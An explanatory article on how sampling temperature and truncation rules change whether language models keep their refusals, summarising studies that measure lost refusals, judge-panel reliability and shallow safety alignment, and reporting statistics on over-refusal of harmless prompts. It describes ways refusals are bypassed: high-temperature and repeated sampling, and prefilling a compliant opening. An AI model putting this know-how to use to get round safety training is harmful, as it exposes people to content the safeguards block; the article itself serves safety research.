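# Keeping a language model's refusals intact when sampling at high temperature

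## What does temperature do, and why would anyone set it high?

Temperature controls how much chance goes into the text of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same response every time. At a high temperature, its responses vary, which is useful for fiction and for any task that calls for many different attempts. A high temperature also makes the model less likely to refuse requests it would otherwise decline. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping both the refusals and the variety by checking whether the model's most probable response begins as a refusal, and sampling at high temperature only if it does not.

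### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns a score (a "logit") to every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them or more. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Temperature, written T, comes in just before that step. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the standard formula. In shorter notation, a token $i$ with score $z_i$ gets the probability

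$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token. At T=1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned in training. A larger T shrinks the gaps between scores and so flattens the distribution. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token | Score | Probability at T=1 | Probability at T=2 |
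|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 83.1% | 57.9% |
| B | 2 | 11.2% | 21.3% |
| C | 1 | 4.1% | 12.9% |
| D | 0 | 1.5% | 7.8% |

Temperature changes the ratios between probabilities but not their ranking. Raising it from T=1 to T=2 replaces each ratio with its square root, so A goes from about 55 times as likely as D to about 7 times as likely.

Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token (here A), so a given prompt always gets the same response. The formula approaches greedy decoding as T goes to zero. This often works well for short factual answers, but it tends to get stuck repeating itself in longer open-ended text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used beam search, a related method that looks for the most probable whole passage, on OpenAI's GPT-2, and got a news story that repeated the name of one Mexican university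 until it reached the length limit. They found that one reason for this is that each repetition of a phrase makes the model more likely to produce it again.

### Why hot text fell apart, and what truncation does about it

Random sampling has the opposite problem. When Holtzman and colleagues drew tokens from GPT-2's full, unadjusted distribution, the story drifted into gibberish. They blamed the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together hold too much of the probability. In *DiffSampling*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025) pass on the explanation that the tail arises because training pushes a model to give every token at least a little probability, including tokens that would be plainly wrong.

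Raising the temperature can shift far more probability to junk tokens than the four-token table suggests, because a real vocabulary has so many of them. Suppose there is one sensible next token and 100,000 junk tokens, each with a score 15 points lower. Together, the junk tokens hold about 3% of the probability at T=1 and 98% at T=2. A single bad draw can derail a passage, since the model then has to continue from it.

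The usual remedy is truncation, a rule that removes improbable tokens before the draw and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, however probable or improbable they are. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as "nucleus sampling", keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p, from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, instead compares each token with the front-runner. A token $v$ stays if

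$$P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times \max_u P(u)$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is a constant that they suggest setting between 0.05 and 0.1. The p-less rule, from Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, has no constant to choose. A token stays if

$$P(v) \ge \sum_{u} P(u)^2$$

The sum on the right is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution would give the same token. It is close to one when the model is confident and small when the distribution is flat, so the bar moves with the model's confidence at every step. All four rules here act on the probabilities after temperature has flattened them. (Some software truncates first and applies temperature afterwards, which is far gentler, because the tail is already gone.)

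Applied to the two examples at T=2, the rules behave very differently:

| Rule | Kept from the four tokens | Kept from the 100,000 junk tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k=50 | A, B, C, D | 49 |
| Top-p, p=0.9 | A, B, C | about 89,800 |
| Min-p, base 0.1 | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| p-less | A | 0 |

Top-p does badly because it keeps adding tokens until they reach 90% of the probability, and at T=2 most of that 90% is junk. Top-k lets in 49 junk tokens, but together they have less than 3% of the probability. The p-less rule is so strict that it removes even the reasonable alternatives B and C in this case, which affects how much variety it leaves, as discussed below.

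Cutting the tail has some theoretical support. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in real language.

Howard and colleagues saw the top-p failure in a pilot on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, using its default setting of top-p 0.9 and no other truncation. At T=1.5, 70.5% of its completions were degenerate, meaning too incoherent or repetitive to count as either a refusal or an answer. At T=2.0 the figure was 99.97%. Their detector flags a response if, for example, a small separate language model assigns a very low probability to a 32-token stretch of it, or if fewer than half of its four-word sequences are distinct. They switched Llama to p-less for the main experiments. The other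 six models in the study kept their default settings, which combine top-p with a top-k cap of 20 or 64, and degenerate text never exceeded 7.2% of the outputs for any model and dataset. The top-k cap probably kept the rate low for those six.

### What people do with varied samples

Fiction is an obvious use for high temperature, since a writer who asks for several stories wants them to differ. Tan and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write stories for 100 prompts and used an automated judge to compare each with a story sampled at T=1 without truncation. With top-p sampling, the model's stories won 62% of comparisons at T=1.0, 4% at T=1.5 and none at T=2.0. With p-less sampling, they won 55%, 58% and 66% at the same temperatures. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the p-less win rate fell from 69% to 60% over the same range, so p-less seems to keep stories from getting much worse as temperature rises,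 but does not reliably improve them.

A second use is self-consistency, a method in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common final answer is chosen. This only helps if the attempts differ, and greedy decoding would repeat the same solution. How much a higher temperature helps seems to depend on the rest of the set-up. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025) reports that raising T from 0.8 to 1.5 increased the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of combined outputs from 0.557 to 0.636 when the prompt contained representative examples. With randomly chosen examples, the score fell slightly, from 0.596 to 0.591.

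People also sample varied text to make synthetic data, which one model writes and another trains on, because near-duplicates add little. Variety also helps in search problems. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) found that, for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising T from 0.25 to 1.0 made the candidate molecules more diverse with no loss of validity. Above 1.0, fewer candidates met the design constraint.

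### How much useful variety does it add?

Temperature affects creativity less than its reputation as a "creativity" dial suggests. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, generated stories at a range of temperatures and found that temperature correlated only weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no discernible correlation between temperature and "convergent" creativity, which is roughly how well an idea fits the task rather than how many different ideas there are.

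Some of the diversity that metrics measure at high temperatures is noise. Franceschelli and Musolesi tested a model specialised in mathematics on 1,000 problems, using top-p 0.9. As temperature rose from 1.0 to 2.0, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 30.2%. A score based on distinct word sequences rose almost fivefold, but a score based on differences in meaning fell from 0.72 to 0.58.

Stricter truncation removes the noise, along with much of the variety. On QASC, a set of science questions, Tan and colleagues measured diversity of 0.62 for min-p and 0.63 for p-less at T=1.0. At T=2.0 both were at 0.64, while top-p reached 1.00 by producing garbage. Sampling at T=2.0 under a strict rule can therefore be much milder than a reader would expect from so high a temperature. Science questions may simply leave little room for variety, though, and stories presumably leave more. *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free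 Sampling* (2025) found something similar on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, where diversity was already above 93% at T=0.5 and raising the temperature mainly reduced accuracy.

Other methods can also produce variety, and high temperature can be limited to parts of a text. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in a mix of languages at T=1.0 gives about as much diversity as English-only thinking at T=2.0. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) traced the loss of accuracy in mathematics to wrong tokens at a limited number of sensitive positions. They trained a small classifier to predict where a random draw is risky, then decoded greedily at those positions and at high temperature elsewhere. This improved the trade-off between quality and diversity.

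The sharpest dispute is over min-p. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that it improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B at T=1.5 scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At T=1.0 the scores were 30.9% and 27.7%, so min-p also lost a lot of accuracy at the higher temperature. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, min-p still scored 24.6% at T=3.0, while top-p fell to 0.5%. Min-p kept the model producing recognisable answers, which has some value. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the result is weak evidence that the answers were any good.

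Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and rejected the general claim. The original human study had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data it collected. When they ran 12 separate comparisons of min-p with the two other samplers, five favoured min-p at the usual 5% level, and only one still did after a correction for running so many tests. They then swept nine models on GSM8K over 31 temperatures and found that min-p was about as good as the other samplers once each got the same amount of tuning. (With a corrected prompt format it came out ahead on 2 of 12 models.)

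The two sides are largely answering different questions. The sweep compares the samplers' scores with each at its own best temperature, while Nguyen and colleagues mostly fix the temperature and compare how much each sampler degrades. The one human comparison that remained significant after correction was for quality at T=3.0, against plain temperature sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures, where every sampler does worse in absolute terms. So someone who has already decided to use T=2.0 has good reason to prefer min-p or p-less to top-p alone. The case for using T=2.0 at all is much weaker and probably depends on the task. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* shares one author with the min-p paper and two with the three-author p-less paper.

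### Refusals, and how to count them

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on judgments about which responses are better, commonly using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). One aim of this safety training is for the model to decline harmful requests and still help with the rest.

Howard and colleagues define a refusal as a response that explicitly or implicitly declines to carry out the central request. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is an explicit refusal. If a user asks how to break into a house, a reply that only explains why burglary is illegal is an implicit one. A response that attempts the task but adds warnings is not a refusal, nor is one that reports that the task is impossible.

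Models also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. The benchmark JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones. Under greedy decoding, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B refused 97 of the harmful prompts and 31 of the harmless ones.

With 2,650 prompts, seven models and ten samples per prompt at each of three temperatures, there are too many responses for people to read, so Howard and colleagues used a panel of three smaller models built for safety classification: WildGuard, Shieldstral-3B and Qwen3Guard-4B-Gen. Each votes on whether a response is a refusal, and the majority decides. The panel first labels the greedy response to each prompt, to establish what the model refuses by default, and then labels the samples. Because such judges are unreliable on gibberish, the degeneracy detector also scores every output. Each sample from a prompt the model refused under greedy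 decoding is then classified as a preserved refusal, a coherent non-refusal, or degenerate or unresolved. Without the last category, incoherent output could be mistaken for a failure to refuse.

Three authors checked the panel by labelling 50 responses without seeing its verdicts. The panel agreed with their majority on 45. In each of the other five, the panel labelled the response a refusal, while two of the three humans did not. Two of these responses declined to supply things that do not exist, such as the medical records of Sherlock Holmes. Fifty is a small sample (the 95% interval for agreement runs from 79% to 96%), but pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 82–90% of the time, so the panel seems about as consistent as a person, with perhaps a slight tendency to overcount refusals.

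Nguyen and colleagues wrote in their 2024 ethics statement that high temperatures might help people get around safety training, but that they knew of no cases of this. With this panel, Howard and colleagues found that all seven models they tested lost refusals.

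## How many refusals are lost as temperature rises?

At T=2.0, models lose on average about one in twelve of their greedy refusals under direct sampling (ordinary sampling with no safety gate). Howard and colleagues measured greedy-refusal preservation, the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding whose sampled output is still a coherent refusal. It averaged 91.9% across the seven models they tested and ranged from 83.98% to 97.87% across individual models and benchmarks. The risk is higher with repeated sampling, as 14.50% to 38.17% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. Earlier work had found that decoding settings alone can weaken a model's safeguards.

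### From T=1.0 to T=2.0

The 2,650 prompts come from three benchmarks: 200 from JailbreakBench, 450 from XSTest, and 2,000 from WildJailbreak. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with safe ones to catch over-refusal. The WildJailbreak prompts used here are all plain requests, with no attempt at disguise. By the benchmarks' labels, a model should refuse 1,300 of the prompts and answer the other 1,350. Under greedy decoding, each model refused between 1,107 and 1,313 of the 2,650 prompts. Each response was at most 128 tokens long.

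In the table below, the preservation columns average the three benchmarks with equal weight. The any-of-ten columns give the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten samples is a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | Preserved, T=1.0 | Preserved, T=1.5 | Preserved, T=2.0 | Any-of-ten, T=1.0 | Any-of-ten, T=1.5 | Any-of-ten, T=2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 92.8% | 91.5% | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
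| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 86.7% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 94.6% | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 95.2% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98.4% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 97.9% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The share of refusals preserved fell with each increase in temperature, for every model on every benchmark. The average was 96.8% at T=1.0, 95.1% at T=1.5 and 91.9% at T=2.0. About 40% of the loss at T=2.0 had therefore already occurred at T=1.0, where sampling uses the model's learned probabilities unchanged. Llama and Qwen3.8 lost relatively few refusals up to T=1.5 and then dropped sharply, while most of Qwen2.5's loss came earlier.

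Part of Qwen3.8's drop comes from degenerate output, which counts as a refusal not preserved. In the main experiments at T=2.0, this model had the highest rate of degenerate output (7.18%) on WildJailbreak, where preservation was also at its lowest (83.98%). Perhaps nearly half of that 16-point loss is therefore incoherent text rather than compliance. But Qwen3.8's refusals do weaken, because it still has the second-highest any-of-ten rate, which excludes degenerate output.

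Larger models don't seem to keep more of their refusals. Qwen3.8 is the largest of the seven and has the lowest average preservation at T=2.0, and Google's open model Gemma-4-E4B does worse than the smaller E2B under identical sampling settings. Comparisons between families are less clear because each family has its own truncation rule. Preservation for Llama on JailbreakBench also had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across the ten seeds, so a single run could easily be off by that much.

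### Some lost refusals are no loss

Greedy-refusal preservation counts every greedy refusal as worth keeping, including refusals of harmless requests. Of Gemma-4-E2B's 1,313 greedy refusals, 228 were on prompts labeled harmless. Losing some of those refusals makes a model more useful. Gemma-4-E4B, for example, answered 71.0% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts under greedy decoding and 76.6% at T=2.0.

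On the harmful prompts alone, the refusal rate at T=2.0 was lower than under greedy decoding in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen3.8 on WildJailbreak had the largest drop, from 88.3% to 78.7%. One combination showed no change, and Gemma-4-E2B refused slightly more often on two benchmarks.

Howard and colleagues also found that high temperature rarely makes a model produce harmful text on prompts that it answers harmlessly under greedy decoding. At T=2.0, the judge panel rated between 0.72% (Qwen3.5) and 1.40% (Llama) of these samples as harmful, and at such low rates some of those ratings are probably mistakes. Lost refusals therefore look like the larger problem, although a response that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful.

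### At T=1.0 and below

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, covers the lower temperatures. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the October 2026 revision reports on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen gave each of them 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds, which makes 20 configurations per prompt and 70,080 responses in all. A judge model labelled each response REFUSE, PARTIAL (limited information with caveats) or COMPLY. The Safety Stability Index of a prompt is the share of its responses that carry the most common label:

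$$\text{SSI}(p) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$, and $N$ is the total number of responses. A prompt with 14 refusals, four partial answers and two full answers scores 14/20, or 0.7. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8. A second measure, the flip rate, is the share of prompts whose responses have at least two different labels.

Averaged over the models, the index fell from 0.977 at T=0 to 0.942 at T=1.0. The change is small because most prompts get the same label every time. The flip rate shows the effect more clearly. With five responses per prompt at each temperature, it was:

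| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T=0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| T=0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| T=0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| T=1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

On average, more than half of the increase between T=0 and T=1.0 happens by T=0.3, so a low temperature does not guarantee stable decisions. Pooling all 20 responses per prompt gives flip rates of 18.4% to 27.7%, partly because more responses give a prompt more chances to flip.

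In theory the T=0 row should be all zeros, but graphics processors can add numbers in a different order depending on what else they are processing, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastic CHAOS*). In Larsen's tests, Llama produced identical text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

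Howard and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At T=1.0, Larsen's flip rate for Qwen2.5 (22.8%) is fairly close to Howard and colleagues' any-of-ten rate (17.2%), but for Llama the flip rate is 23.6% and the any-of-ten rate is 3.2%. The measures differ in several ways (Larsen's, for instance, includes changes to and from PARTIAL and prompts that the model answers by default), but truncation probably explains a large part of the gap. Larsen switched off top-p and top-k, while Howard and colleagues ran Llama with the strict p-less rule, which leaves few alternatives to the leading token at T=1.0. Temperature is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless the truncation rule is also known.

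Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, collected about 322,000 responses from nine models, more models than Larsen or Howard and colleagues tested. They combined six temperatures from 0 to 1.0 with three levels of numerical precision, since many people run models in a compressed ("quantized") form that stores each weight with fewer bits. Temperature was a bigger risk than compression, which was usually neutral for safety and did not systematically compound the effect of temperature. For vulnerable models, the flip rate reached 53.0% at T=1.0, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

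Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, also refuse less at high temperatures. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such models to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning, a method they call PreSafe. They varied the sampling settings for two of these models. The share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse generally rose with temperature, and on WildJailbreak it rose markedly once the temperature passed 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects.

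The trend in this test is more trustworthy than the exact failure rates. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and in their comparison of four judges, nearly a quarter of the responses that GPT-4o-mini flagged as failures were not failures by the consensus standard. The two models had also had unusual safety training, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary reasoning models.

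*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that average harmfulness was higher at T=0.7 than at T=0 for every Llama-based model tested, but found no discernible effect for Mistral-based models.

### Why an average can stay flat

In one of Larsen's results, the compliance rate was lowest, at 3.0%, at T=1.0, which seems to contradict the idea that refusals are lost as temperature rises. Together with the modest changes in attack success that Prasad and Pal report, this might suggest that temperature hardly matters for safety.

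The average refusal rate shows only the net change, so it doesn't change if a model loses a refusal on one prompt and gains one on another. For example, Gemma-4-E2B refused 221 of the 450 XSTest prompts under greedy decoding. At T=2.0 it kept 94.48% of those refusals, so about 12 were lost in an average run. Yet its refusal rate on the 200 harmful prompts rose from 83.5% to 85.05%, and its answer rate on the 250 harmless ones barely changed, because new refusals, perhaps as many as 13 per run, replaced the lost ones.

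Small disturbances other than temperature can do the same. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with 8-bit copies of themselves, which are almost indistinguishable from the originals in the probabilities they assign to text. All decoding was greedy. The judge's label changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of the prompts, while the overall rate of harmful output moved by at most 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. (Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, which leaves many prompts close to the boundary, so flips are probably less common in normal use.)

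A high flip rate is therefore not evidence that a model has become less safe on average. Whether flips cancel out depends a lot on how often the model refuses to begin with. Qwen3.5 refuses 97 of the 100 harmful JailbreakBench prompts under greedy decoding, so 97 responses can flip to compliance and only three can flip to refusal. Almost any added randomness will lower the refusal rate of a model like this. A weaker model that already complies with many harmful requests can gain refusals as well as lose them. This probably partly explains why Prasad and Pal see very high flip rates in vulnerable models alongside fairly steady averages.

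### How gibberish and judge errors affect the counts

Larsen suggests instead that compliance was low at T=1.0 because some of the text was too incoherent to help anyone. This is plausible, since those runs didn't remove improbable tokens and responses could be up to 512 tokens long. The judge had no label for gibberish, so it had to label incoherent responses REFUSE, PARTIAL or COMPLY. An incoherent response is unlikely to count as full compliance, so it would tend to make the model look safer. Compliance can also fall because full answers turn into partial ones.

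Because Howard and colleagues count degenerate output separately, their figures avoid this problem. For the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding, they are:

| Temperature | Samples that are coherent non-refusals | Samples that are degenerate or unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| T=1.0 | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| T=1.5 | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| T=2.0 | 6.2% | 1.2% |

Both rates rise with temperature. Coherent responses replace most of the lost refusals, so the loss is real, at least for this model with its own truncation settings.

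The flip rate also depends on how responses are labeled. Larsen's pooled flip rate, averaged over the four models, was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% with PARTIAL counted as compliance and to 11.4% with PARTIAL counted as refusal. The 17.8% figure is the closest match to Howard and colleagues' definition, which does not count an attempt at the task with warnings attached as a refusal.

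The judge models also add noise. Larsen's main judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so its verdicts were also random draws. Qwen2.5 produced exactly the same text in all five greedy runs for 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. For Llama, it gave mixed labels to one of 643 such prompts. Larsen also had a second judge label two of the models. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for those models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter also removes responses that really are borderline, so the drop isn't a clean estimate of judge error, but much of the instability remained after filtering.

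Truncated replies are also harder to label reliably. Kaya limited replies to 128 tokens and compared the judge's labels with human ones, though Kaya was the only human labeller. The labels disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that reached the limit and 12.9% of those that ended before it. Many of the truncated replies opened with something like a refusal, began to comply and were then cut off. Kaya tended to label these harmful, and the judge did not. For one model, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful and Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Replies that start to refuse and then comply are probably more common when someone other than the model has written the opening words.

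Howard and colleagues' panel may similarly overcount refusals. If so, some of the refusals they count as preserved are not refusals, and the true losses are somewhat larger than they report. The panel disagreed with the human labels in only five cases, too few to estimate how much larger.

### The risk in drawing many samples

People who raise the temperature often want many samples per prompt, for self-consistency or for synthetic data. The chance that a single sample isn't a refusal is then less important than the chance that any of them isn't. Joshi and colleagues make the general argument that a single deterministic run underestimates the risk of rare but dangerous completions. If one sample from prompt $i$ is a coherent non-refusal with probability $q_i$, the chance of at least one in $k$ independent draws is

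$$1 - (1 - q_i)^k$$

For Qwen2.5 at T=2.0, $q_i$ averages 6.2% over the harmful prompts the model refuses. If every prompt had this same probability, ten draws would produce at least one non-refusal for $1 - 0.938^{10}$, or 47%, of them. If the model instead always answered 6.2% of the prompts and never answered the rest, the rate after ten draws would still be 6.2%. The observed rate after ten draws is 25.11%, about midway between the two, so the risk is concentrated in some of the prompts.

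The 6.2% covers the 1,019 refused prompts with a harmful label, and the 25.11% covers all 1,107 refused prompts. This difference barely affects the comparison. The 25.11% any-of-ten rate corresponds to 278 prompts, and even if all of them were among the 1,019, the rate would be only 27%.

The 10,190 samples included about 630 non-refusals, which came from at most 278 prompts, so an affected prompt averaged more than two non-refusals in ten samples. At T=1.0 this average is about the same, but fewer prompts are affected. A higher temperature thus seems to weaken refusals mainly by making more prompts unreliable, and less by making the unreliable ones worse.

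The any-of-ten rate is also more sensitive to judge errors than the single-sample rate. If a judge mistook 1% of refusals for non-refusals, independently each time, a model that always refused would have an any-of-ten rate of nearly 10%. In the small human check of the panel, most of the humans agreed with all 25 of its non-refusal labels. This is reassuring, but 25 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

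Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm. Perhaps safety training gives a model clearer guidance on self-harm than on whether reproducing a text is harmful. Within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable.

Full compliance was concentrated too. Larsen saw it at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, or 13%. Within that group, the median expected number of attempts needed to get a compliant answer was two, so the model typically complied about half the time, and most of these cases were not firm refusals broken by an unlucky sample.

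A developer who wants to find prompts that a model refuses only some of the time needs to test each prompt with several samples. For Llama, a single response agreed with the majority of five in 98.7% of cases at T=0, but in only 90.3% at T=1.0. A majority vote can still miss failures that reach users if a service returns many outputs per request. If the model refuses a prompt in nine of ten samples, the majority vote counts it as a refusal, but a user who receives all ten outputs also gets the one that is not a refusal.

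## Why does a higher temperature weaken a refusal?

Refusals usually begin with a few very probable tokens, and a higher temperature makes the other tokens more likely. If sampling picks a different token early, the response may not become a refusal, because safety training mostly shapes how responses begin. However, in Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the most detailed evidence, most responses that don't start with the usual opening are still refusals, worded differently.

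### How the odds change

Dividing the softmax formula for one token by the formula for another cancels the shared total and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_2/T}} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

If the odds are $r$ at T=1, they are $r^{1/T}$ at temperature T, so T=2 takes the square root.

Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.99 at T=1, and one other token has the remaining 0.01. The odds are 99 to 1. At T=2 they fall to about 9.95 to 1, so the refusal token's probability drops to 9.95/10.95, or about 0.91, and the other token's rises from 0.01 to about 0.09.

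Now split the same 1% among a hundred rivals with a probability of 0.0001 each. The odds against each of them are 9,900 to 1 at T=1 and about 99.5 to 1 at T=2. There are a hundred of them, so the refusal token's probability at T=2 is

$$\frac{99.5}{99.5 + 100} \approx 0.50$$

The refusal token has a 99% probability at T=1 in both cases, so you can't distinguish them by that probability alone. Its probability at T=2 depends on how the remaining 1% is distributed among the other tokens.

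A refusal opening is several tokens long, so the risk compounds. With one rival at each of four positions, the chance of producing the whole opening falls from 96% at T=1 to 68% at T=2. With a hundred rivals at each position, it falls to 6%. (The rivals may include other ways to begin a refusal, so these are not the chances of refusing.)

Temperature also has a larger relative effect on firm refusals than on shaky ones. With a single rival, going from T=1 to T=2 raises a 1% chance of sampling the rival to 9%, a 10% chance to 25%, and a 40% chance to 45%. This may be why a higher temperature mostly made more of Qwen2.5's refusals unreliable, with less effect on those that already were.

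The same arithmetic applies to any response. When the most probable first token begins an answer, a higher temperature makes a refusal more likely, which is how models come to refuse some prompts they used to answer, even as they lose other refusals.

### What truncation can remove

Truncation can remove many of these competing tokens, but the result depends on whether it is applied before or after temperature. Howard and colleagues ran their models on vLLM, an open-source serving engine. vLLM divides the scores by the temperature, applies min-p, then top-k and top-p, and then draws a token. Modular's *min p sampling* documentation also puts temperature before the min-p cut-off.

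In that order, the refusal token from the two examples has these probabilities at T=2:

| Truncation rule | One rival at 0.01 | A hundred rivals at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Top-p, p=0.95 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Top-k, k=20 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Min-p, base 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| p-less | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Top-p hardly helps with the hundred rival tokens, since it keeps 91 of them. Min-p removes all hundred but keeps the single stronger rival. At T=2, min-p with a base of 0.1 keeps any token that had at least 1% of the most likely token's probability at T=1, and this rival had 1.01%.

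Applying top-p before temperature would remove every other token in both examples, because the refusal token already has more than 95% of the probability at T=1. The model would then always sample the refusal token, whatever the temperature. However, its output would also be less varied wherever it is confident. The order makes no difference for top-k, because temperature does not change the ranking of tokens.

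Truncation is much better at removing many improbable tokens than a few plausible ones. Even under the strict p-less rule, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 8% of its refusals at T=2.0, so the rule must have kept alternative tokens at some positions.

### Why the first few words matter most

In principle, a model could begin a response badly and still refuse a sentence later. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training does little to encourage this. They call the problem shallow safety alignment. If $h$ is a harmful response to a prompt $x$, and $h_1$ is its first token, the model's probability of producing it is

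$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a harmful response very unlikely by reducing only the chance of a harmful start. The chance of continuing harmfully after such a start can stay close to one.

In a test of two older models on 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the safety-trained Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The base versions, which had no safety training, were then given the first words of a refusal. The base Llama gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions without these words, 16.4% after "I cannot" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma the rates were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. A model trained only to predict text therefore tends to continue a refusal once it has started, so safety training can prevent most harmful responses by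 making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of the trained and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The difference, measured by KL divergence, was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Training may include few examples of a model starting to comply and then refusing, for two possible reasons. People who write example responses for training rarely write one like this. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. A higher temperature can then weaken the refusal, because a random draw may start the response with compliance, a situation that training barely covered.

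### Training refusals to go deeper

The remedy that Qi and colleagues propose is to train on "safety recovery examples", in which a response begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. Each example combines a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model learns to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful response. To keep its ordinary behaviour intact, it also trains on harmless instructions $x'$ paired with its own original responses $y'$. The full objective is to minimise

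$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y' \mid x')\right]$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. They applied this to the safety-trained Llama-2-7B, using 256 harmful instructions.

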